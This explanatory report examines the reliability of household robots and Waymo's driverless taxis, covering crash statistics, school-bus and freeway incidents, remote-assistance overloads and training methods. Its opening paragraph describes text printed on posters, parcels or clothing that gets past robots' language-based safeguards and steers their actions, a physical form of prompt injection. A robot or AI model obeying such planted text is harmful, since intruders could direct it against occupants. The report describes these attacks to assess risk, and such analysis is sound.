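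But the calculation treats all failures as equally bad and assumes that an attacker has to enter the home. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on the safety of physical AI, point to trials in which text on posters and bags got past real robots' language-based safeguards, in different light and from different distances and angles. This is the physical version of the planted instructions that can mislead language models. It is more worrying than a patch that only makes a robot clumsy, because an attacker can use text to direct the robot's actions. A parcel or a visitor's T-shirt could carry such text into a home without a break-in. A thief would have a reason to try this on a robot that can open the front door, and a popular robot would also attract pranks. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) presents a test suite for VLAs that attacks the wording of instructions as well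 as the image.

Widely sold robots are also vulnerable because every copy runs the same model. If 100,000 robots each have a 1% chance of an ordinary failure on any day, and these failures are independent, the maker can expect about 1,000 a day and plan for them. An attack with a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the whole fleet on a given day would add only 100 failures a day on average, but all 100,000 robots would fail at once. A printed pattern still has to get in front of each camera, so an attack on this scale would need something that enters many homes, such as packaging. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many homes and hospitals, and that a permanent network connection would create its own security risks.

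Safety near people is the strongest reason to care about the worst case. A robot that drops one shirt in a hundred is a good product, but one that anyone can cause to swing a pan of boiling water is not, even if this rarely happens. Engineers can sometimes limit the harm without making the model robust, for example by using a slow, weak arm that can't hit anyone hard. Alt and colleagues observe that current safety standards mainly address such collisions, not harms like a robot handing a knife to a toddler. Limiting strength also doesn't work for a robot that has to lift patients.

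A robot that is reliable on average is good enough for jobs such as folding clothes or picking up toys, where strangers have little access, a failure wastes only minutes and the robot is too weak to injure anyone. Adversarial robustness matters for robots that admit visitors, handle medicines or valuables, or use heat, blades or great force near people. It also matters for machines that work among strangers, such as robotaxis. Alt and colleagues doubt that customers will always insist on safety first, because employers have adopted technologies that severely harmed workers before regulators acted. Good sales would therefore not show that a robot is safe for these jobs.

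A maker can avoid much of the problem by selling a robot that only does laundry. A robot meant for open-ended physical work can't be limited this way, because it might have to both fold shirts and answer the door. Its maker could require a person's approval before it unlocks a door or picks up a knife, but each such rule reduces the work the robot can do on its own.

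## Driverless taxis in new cities and unusual events

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. They make more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, but they have kept making a few rare mistakes after Waymo tried to fix them.

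### A limited job with help on call

Waymo's cars have Level 4 automation, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive under all conditions. None exists yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

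Waymo decides which streets and types of road its cars may use, and it can suspend the service in a storm. Broad generalization, as Chollet defines it, includes handling situations that a system's makers could not have foreseen. Waymo tries to keep such situations rare through these restrictions.

Each car carries a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, so it doesn't have to work out a junction's layout from scratch. It compares the map with readings from three kinds of sensor. Cameras capture signs and colours, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures how fast things are moving. One bad condition rarely disables all three. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar.

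Waymo also tests its software in simulation. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a set of unofficial notes by kvynlim, Waymo described its system in December 2025 as a driver, a simulator and a critic, all powered by one large model. The simulator creates traffic situations, and the critic looks for flaws in how the driver handles them. In an earlier study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive, because software that obeys the speed limit would not repeat a speeding driver's mistake.

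Before Waymo removes the human driver, it checks each version of the software against acceptance criteria. On the road, a car that can't continue can stop, and a car that is unsure can ask a remote assistant a question. The assistant supplies information but doesn't drive the car.

### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about a third of them in the previous six months. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties. Its own figures come from reports that federal rules require, and they include every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the Waymo was parked in a valid parking space. The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

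Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo adjusts the human rate to match where its cars drive. If $h_k$ is the human crash rate in area $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

$$b=\sum_k w_k h_k.$$

Suppose human drivers have eight crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their average is 3.5. If Waymo drives three quarters of its miles downtown, the human benchmark adjusted to match is 6.5. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can have a large effect on the result.

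The table gives crashes per million miles in which anyone was reported injured.

| City | Public service began | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 2024 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
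| Atlanta | 2025 | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | – | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The overall figures correspond to about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or three crashes instead of 58. Because there were only three, the interval is wider, at about 85% to 99%. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

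Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. The largest gain was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%).

For *Rise of the machines*, an outside check by IIHS (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result. The two studies aren't fully independent,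 because both rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on the crash reports that companies file.

The IIHS results also varied more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The 35% doesn't directly contradict Waymo's 90% for injuries in San Francisco, because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property and built its benchmark differently, but the difference shows how much a city's figure depends on the method.

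The cars are better at avoiding crashes they would cause than crashes other drivers would cause. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 comparison based on the mix of crash types rather than mileage, also points to fewer junction and single-vehicle crashes.

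Three features of the comparison may flatter the cars:

- Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.
- Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty, as Auto Service World reports, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole gap, because crashes in which any airbag opened also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.
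- The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars as well. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a 90% reduction in injury claims against the newer cars, compared with 92% against all cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, but no comparable mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers.

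### Entering a new city

A launch usually follows these steps:

1. **Mapping and supervised tests.** Specialists sit at the wheel while the cars record the streets. Waymo planned to start this way in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).
2. **Permission.** In August 2026, Nevada's regulator allowed Waymo to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in the county around Las Vegas, subject to conditions.
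3. **A small opening.** Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* describes a first service area of nearly 24 square miles in September, with riders gaining access gradually.
4. **Extension.** In October, Waymo added almost 250 square miles within a week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, as reported by Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

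Waymo's early launches were slow. The project began in 2009, opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco two years later. In September 2026, Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the same time, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It first extended its San Diego service only eight weeks after opening there. This pace would be hard to explain if Waymo had to teach its software to drive again in each city. Skills such as predicting a cyclist's path or yielding to an oncoming car probably carry over, though each city needs a new map. But Waymo has published little about how much it retrains the software for each city, and some of the acceleration may come from more money and more cars.

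The crash rates also suggest good transfer. Austin and Atlanta, the newest cities in the table, had 0.52 and 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.56 to 0.86 in the three older ones. Atlanta's rate is based on only seven crashes, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.33 to 1.67, but even the upper end is far below the human benchmark. Atlanta's record of no serious-injury crashes is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same risk would have a 15% chance of having none.

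These figures measure what Waymo can achieve in a city it has prepared for. Waymo maps the streets first, whereas Sunday and Figure put their robots into homes without using any data from those homes. A Waymo taxi is therefore more comparable to a household robot whose maker has already surveyed the house.

Waymo's Las Vegas fleet is also a test of transfer to a new vehicle, because most of its cars are the new Ojai, with the company's sixth-generation driving system. The crash record probably comes mostly from the older Jaguars, so it can't yet show how well the software's performance carries over to the Ojai.

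Waymo's crash data also provide little evidence about driving in snow. The cities they cover get almost none, and the data end before the Denver launch, so they don't include a Denver winter. There is also little evidence from abroad. In Tokyo, where traffic keeps to the left, Waymo planned to begin in 2025 by having people drive the cars to collect data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) studies ways to avoid collecting such demonstrations in every new city.

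### Freeways and closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

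California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, which СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) lists as the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The article also reports that freeway tests continue with specialists at the wheel. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

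A car that relies on a map is likely to have trouble with a closed lane, because the map shows the road as open. The car has to follow cones or a police officer's directions instead of the map. Road workers may also be standing in the lane, with little time to get away from a car at freeway speed. Whatever the exact cause, the correction made after May did not cover all the situations the cars met in November.

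Waymo says the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not raise an injury count, even one that included freeways. A driverless taxi service can have a low crash rate and still drive in ways that a regulator considers too dangerous to allow.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. NHTSA says a software defect could make a car slow or stop and then pass the bus, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In those cases the car had reacted to something, so the software may have let it proceed too early.

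Waymo finished installing a repair on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December, but the violations continued. In a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five that month after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving, and Waymo refused. By late January, Austin had documented 23 violations that school year, and Atlanta had recorded nine since May, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

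In one case, the human backup caused the error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car illegally drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

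Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 a week, they would meet 40,000 in 20 school weeks, and the 32 violations recorded in the two cities would be fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. This rate is probably too low, because other cities may have missed violations and some encounters involve buses that aren't loading. Still, cars that handle nearly every bus correctly can keep causing incidents, much as Controller C fails only when a towel hangs over the stove.

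In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterward. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is hidden in NHTSA's public filing, so outsiders can't calculate failure rates before and after the repair. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays.

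In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison reflects the car's fast reaction, but it assumes that the human would have been driving at the same speed before braking. A cautious person who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the cars behave near schools.

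### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them.

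Remote help is cheap when cars need it at different times. If $N$ cars each ask $r$ questions an hour and an answer takes $t$ hours, the average number of assistants at work is

$$Nrt.$$

For example, if 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes one minute, they keep about 17 assistants busy. If a power cut makes every car request help once every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 assistants. Cars waiting for an answer also block the cars behind them, which may then need help too.

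Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and later changed the software to give the cars information about outages, so that they would need fewer confirmations. This addresses one cause of a surge in confirmation requests, but a flood or earthquake could cause another surge. In July 2026, Webull quoted engineering professor Ahmed Banafa, who cited more recent robotaxi gridlock in San Francisco as an example of a risk that crash data can miss. That gridlock may have had a different cause.

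### People who interfere on purpose

The easiest attacks on driverless taxis require no knowledge of neural networks. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel immobilised taxis run by Waymo and its rival Cruise in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed still until someone removed the cones. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, after which Waymo suspended its service in the affected area.

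A car that stops when something is wrong usually protects the people around it, but it also lets a pedestrian stop it at will. Passengers may be trapped if a hostile crowd surrounds the car. A human driver might talk to the crowd, reverse or drive away. People might also hesitate to stand in front of a human driver who could lose patience, but Waymo can't deter them in the same way without making its cars dangerous.

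Using several sensors and a map should make driverless taxis harder to crash with a sticker on a sign. The map can still include a stop sign that the camera misreads, and a printed picture of a clear road does not remove a solid object from the lidar data. But these safeguards don't establish how well the cars would withstand a skilled attacker. The crash record doesn't either, because it mostly reflects ordinary traffic, in which other drivers also want to avoid a collision.

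### Why housework is different

A typical American traffic lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 2 metres, which leaves 85 cm on each side. A car can therefore drift by 10 cm and stay safely in its lane, whereas a robot hand that is 10 cm off misses a glass it is reaching for. In the Epoch AI review *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) give this tolerance as one reason they consider navigation more forgiving than manipulation.

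A car also has to avoid touching anything except the road, so its simulator mainly has to predict where things will move. A simulator for housework must reproduce how a towel folds or a wet plate slips, too. Rivière and Denain note that navigation skills transfer more reliably from simulation to the real world. Robots can still learn some tasks that involve contact. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the creator of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to do it from demonstrations, using only cameras. The robot averaged about 52% across the challenges, so it had learned difficult skills but could not perform them dependably.

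A driverless taxi that is unsure what to do on a city street can often stop safely. Stopping is less safe on freeways, where a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard. A laundry robot can also stop, but a robot carrying a pan of boiling water has to put it down somewhere, and a robot lifting a patient can't safely stop halfway.

Waymo's cars also do the same job on every trip, so each trip gives the software more practice at following lanes and yielding to other traffic. They drive on roads with markings and rules designed to make behaviour predictable. A household robot may fold a shirt, empty a dishwasher and open a jar in one morning, and practice at one of these tasks may not help with the others. Its map of the kitchen can also go out of date when its owner moves a chair.

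Maps and human backup are also harder to provide for household robots. A whole fleet of taxis can share one road map, and fares help pay for the remote assistants. A robot maker would have to map each home separately, and a remote assistant who helped with an unfamiliar cupboard would see into the owner's kitchen. Household robots have the advantage that they can move slowly and, if they fail to pick up a sock, simply try again.

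## Whether present methods can make robots reliable enough for open-ended physical work

A household robot has to perform many different actions in sequence, and one bad action can ruin the chore. In January 2026, Figure released a video of a humanoid robot that emptied a dishwasher, put the dishes away, then reloaded the machine and started it. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot performed 61 actions in about four minutes without human help. Open-ended physical work would mean doing hundreds of different chores like this, often in rooms and with objects that nobody had prepared.

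### How reliable each action has to be

Suppose each action succeeds with probability $p$, the outcomes are independent and any failure ruins the chore. The robot then finishes with probability $p^{61}$. At 99% per action,

$$0.99^{61}\approx 54\%.$$

To finish 99% of its chores, the robot would need $p=0.99^{1/61}\approx 99.984\%$, or about one failure in 6,000 actions.

If the robot notices and corrects 90% of its errors, only one action in 1,000 ruins the chore, and the success rate rises from 54% to $0.999^{61}\approx 94\%$.

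Real failures tend to cluster. Suppose half of all kitchens are easy, with 99.9% success per action, and the other half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but the robot finishes 94% of its chores in easy kitchens and 31% in hard ones. Its overall rate of 63% is higher than the 54% it would reach if every kitchen had 99% success per action, but it still fails at most chores in hard kitchens.

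One successful video is weak evidence about $p$, the robot's success rate per action. A robot with a 95% rate would finish only 4% of its chores, but its makers could expect to film a perfect run within about 23 attempts. Figure does not say how many attempts it made.

Some jobs need less than 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. A robot that carries boiling water needs to be far more reliable.

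### How many trials it takes to show it

If a robot's true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$n\approx\frac{3}{q},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 chores, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700.

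For a four-minute chore, 3,000 trials take 200 hours, plus the time to put everything back after each run. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists this resetting among the reasons robots are more expensive to test than language models. Sunday's 785 folding attempts were a large trial for the field, but even with no failures, they could only have shown that the failure rate was below about 0.4%. Strictly, engineers also have to restart the count whenever they retrain the model.

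### Why small mistakes grow

A robot that learns by imitation has particular trouble with long chores because its own mistakes take it outside the training distribution. Skilled demonstrators rarely grip a plate by its edge, so their recordings contain few examples of what to do after such a grip. A robot that grips a plate this way is therefore more likely to make another mistake, even in a familiar kitchen.

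Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how quickly the damage can grow. Suppose a chore takes $T$ decisions, and the robot has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of a mistake at each one as long as it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, which then spoils every later decision. The expected number of spoiled decisions is at most about

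$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

If the robot has also learned to recover within $u$ decisions, the limit falls to about $\varepsilon Tu$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the chore. Without recovery, a robot that makes one mistake per 1,000 decisions spoils up to 29 decisions on average in a chore of 240 decisions, and up to 115 in a chore twice as long. With recovery within five decisions, these limits fall to about 1.2 and 2.4.

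Engineers can teach a robot to recover from mistakes by letting it act, having an expert show what it should have done in the situations it reached, and adding those corrections to the training data. Physical Intelligence uses a version in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) found this less effective than the theory suggests. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts correct mistakes inconsistently, and corrections do little to make the robot faster.

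### More varied data

Training on varied data makes unfamiliar situations familiar, and the home trials are the best evidence that this works. At Sunday, pretraining closed almost all of an 82-point performance gap between the company's own rooms and new places. Broad training also seems to sacrifice little performance on individual tasks. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which one pretrained model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly every task.

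Data from paying customers help too. Weave, a company that folds laundry with Physical Intelligence's models, contributed recordings from its robots. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports in *The Physical Intelligence Layer* that adding these recordings to pretraining halved the number of times people had to step in per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%.

Rare situations are hard to cover with training data. If a striped towel hangs over the stove in one scene in 1,000, a collection of 10,000 scenes contains only about ten examples, and there are many other kinds of rare scene. More varied data will therefore probably raise a robot's success rate from 50% to 90% faster than from 99% to 99.98%.

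A robot also has to remember what it can't see. Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday, told the Florida television station WFTV that many robot models have too little memory for chores that span several rooms. His team scanned more than 500 homes and trained its model to use a 3D map as it worked. The robot would still need a map of each new home.

### Practice on the robot's own mistakes

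Demonstrations record what people do, so they leave out most of the mistakes that a particular robot makes. Amin and colleagues had robots practise each task by reinforcement learning, with a method called RECAP:

1. Robots attempt the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. A failure counts as a very large number of steps.
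3. Software uses these predictions to label each action "positive" if it led to enough progress and "negative" if it did not. Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy trains on all the data, including the labels. At run time, its input asks for a positive action.

For example, suppose the value function predicts 40 more steps as the robot reaches for a cup. Ten steps later, a robot on schedule would have 30 left. If the prediction is 25, the robot is five steps ahead. If the robot has knocked the cup over and the prediction has risen to 60, the robot is 30 steps behind.

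Practice roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks (making espresso and folding varied laundry) and more than doubled successes per hour. Success rates reached about 90% or higher on every task except folding varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

Making an espresso takes about seven steps, so 90% success corresponds to about 98.5% per step if all the steps are equally hard. The 61-action chore needs a much higher success rate per action to be as reliable. At 99% per action, the whole chore succeeds 54% of the time. Halving the failure rate per action raises that to 74%, and reaching 99% takes six halvings in total.

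Each further halving of the failure rate leaves the robot fewer failures to learn from. At a failure rate of 10%, 600 attempts contain about 60 failures, but at 0.1% they more often than not contain none. The practice also requires people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene, and the best results came from separate training for each task. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a faster method that needs only a few hours of data for precise tasks.

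In another experiment, Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt in a position that often made the robot fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can evidently remove a known weakness. But KataGo also learned to beat each attack it had trained on and then lost to new ones, so this result doesn't show that the robot would withstand someone searching for other positions that make it fail.

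### Simulation with randomized conditions

Simulated robots can practise without breaking anything, but they may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Engineers therefore vary properties such as friction and weight between simulations. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work in the real world, because real conditions are then like one more variation.

Helix 02 shows where this method is strong. It has three parts that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction. The next uses cameras, touch sensors and joint positions to produce target positions for the whole body 200 times a second. The third, called System 0, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

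Figure trained its System 0 network entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 randomized worlds running in parallel, and the network then worked on real robots. It learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Another company, Skild AI, pretrains its models on large-scale simulations of many kinds of robot. Rivière and Denain report that its system can adapt to jammed motors and missing limbs.

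Balance is relatively easy to simulate because it depends mostly on the robot's own body, whose size and weight engineers can measure. Dishes, towels and food are harder to model. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the complexity of physical environments. Simulation has made walking more reliable, but there is little evidence that it can do the same for handling unfamiliar objects.

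### Learned world models

A robot can also learn its own simulator, or "world model." *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers many things, including video generators and models that predict future observations and actions together. In principle, a robot that can predict that a glass will tip over can choose another movement before touching it, which would prevent the error instead of correcting it afterward.

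The measured gains are smaller than this suggests. *JEPA-WAM* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 to predict how the scene would change as well as how to move. The model predicts a compressed description of future images, so it doesn't have to generate every pixel. Success on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus rose from 84.5% to 86.3%, eliminating about one in nine failures. Another paper had reported 85.7% for the ordinary π0.5, so more than half of this gain is within the usual variation between papers.

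This experiment also leaves the main idea untested, because the robot never compared possible actions by predicting their results. It made predictions only during training, and the engineers removed the part of the network that made them before using the policy.

### Does a robust robot need to understand causes?

In an ordinary kitchen, a stove's indicator lamp is lit when the stove is hot and off when it is cold. If someone covers the lamp with a glowing sticker, it looks lit even when the stove is cold. A robot can handle this if it has learned that the stove's heat turns on the lamp, not the reverse.

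Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what. They describe the environment as a set of variables connected by causes. An intervention $\sigma$ changes some of these variables from outside, for example by forcing the lamp on or moving an object. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and chooses a policy $\pi_\sigma$. Its utility $U$ measures how well the decision turns out. Suppose its average utility is never more than $\delta$ below that of the best possible policy $\pi^*_\sigma$:

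$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta\qquad\text{for every }\sigma.$$

By the theorem, an outsider could then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. When $\delta$ is small, the model's errors are at most proportional to $\delta$, and if the agent is perfect, the model is exact. The reverse also holds, because anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions after an intervention.

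The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot has to treat a burner as hot or cold and earns one point for being right. A tester tells it that someone has forced the burner cold with probability $q$. If the burner is otherwise hot with probability $h$, a perfect robot treats it as hot only when

$$(1-q)\,h>\tfrac12.$$

The tester raises $q$ until the robot switches. If the robot switches at $q=0.375$, then $h=0.5/0.625=0.8$, so the tester has learned from the robot's choices how often the burner is hot. With similar tests on other variables, the tester can also learn which variables affect which others.

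The result is relevant to both barriers to general competence, because Richens and Everitt count moved objects and adversarial changes to inputs as interventions. But it applies only to agents that make good decisions after interventions on every variable in the environment, and no robot comes close to doing this. An agent that handles fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model.

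The theorem also covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as judging whether a stove is on. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to decisions that change the environment, such as a robot's decision to move a pan. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals over several steps in a fully visible environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of a partly random world, which is closer to a robot's situation.

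Training may still not produce such a model. If the lamp and the stove always go together in the data, more of the same data won't show which one causes the other. A robot could find out by switching the stove on, which is a good reason to let robots practise. The theorem is also no reason to prefer a particular design, because an ordinary VLA could carry the same causal information in its weights without a separate world model.

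### A language model that calls fixed skills

Engineers can give a language model a small set of movements and let it decide which to use, instead of training one network to do everything. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HomeBody* with GPT Astra and a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen with cameras and lidar. Astra used the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which served as a memory of things the robot could no longer see.

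The model could then call skills for walking somewhere, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. Each skill reported whether it had worked, so the model could try again or change its plan. In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. In the other, a person asked for their medicine without saying where it was. Astra found the right drawer in its stored images, and the robot fetched the medicine.

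Nobody had trained the system in that kitchen, so the demonstrations are good evidence that a language model's general knowledge can transfer to a new home. But two tasks are too few to establish a success rate, and the robot can't fold a shirt or pour a drink unless someone adds a skill for it.

The arithmetic shows that noticing errors is very valuable. A supervising model could improve reliability this way, but it can also interrupt actions that would have worked. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on LIBERO's simulated arm in several ways. When the models chose each movement themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained VLA, but still worse than the VLA alone. The best supervisors came close to the VLA's success rate and improved results on tasks it could not do by itself.

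These tests predate GPT Astra, and newer models were generally better supervisors, so the remaining gap may already have closed. Speed is a harder limit. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance, while the language models managed fewer than one. HomeBody avoids this problem by having the language model decide what to do and faster software handle the movement.

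### Narrow jobs with people on call

The most dependable way to get useful work from an imperfect robot is to limit the job and have a person ready to help, as Waymo does. Ultra, another company that uses Physical Intelligence's models, has robots packing real customer orders in warehouses. Over one full shift, its robot worked with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after many robots, as long as the robots rarely needed help at the same time.

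Help from remote workers turns many failures into short delays, and each rescue produces a new training example. But some damage happens faster than a person can react, as when a robot drops a glass. Relying on this help also makes the robot less general, since its maker has to choose jobs that a remote worker can understand and take over.

### What robots were doing in 2026

Rivière and Denain sorted tasks by how close robots were, as of February 2026, to doing them in regular use. "Validated in lab" meant robots had shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability, while "early research" meant they had managed only fragments of the task.

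| Task | Category in February 2026 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Commercial use | – |
| Delivering food | Pilot use | – |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 99.1% of garments in unfamiliar homes (Sunday) |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | 56% of whole chores, including living rooms and towels, in unfamiliar homes (Figure) |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One tidying demonstration in an unfamiliar kitchen (HomeBody) |
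| Cooking simple meals | Early research | A sweet potato in an air fryer, after coaching (π0.7) |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | – |

Warehouse robots can be highly reliable when the job is simple and the surroundings are stable. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan handles items from books to bags of sweets, works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't manage an item.

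Robots have made the most progress since February in laundry. At that time, the best evidence of sustained work came from DYNA Robotics, whose robots had folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers, with 99% passing inspection. Those towels were simple and uniform, but Sunday has since reached a similar rate with many kinds of garment in unfamiliar homes. Weave's robots fold mixed clothing in a San Francisco laundromat, with people on call.

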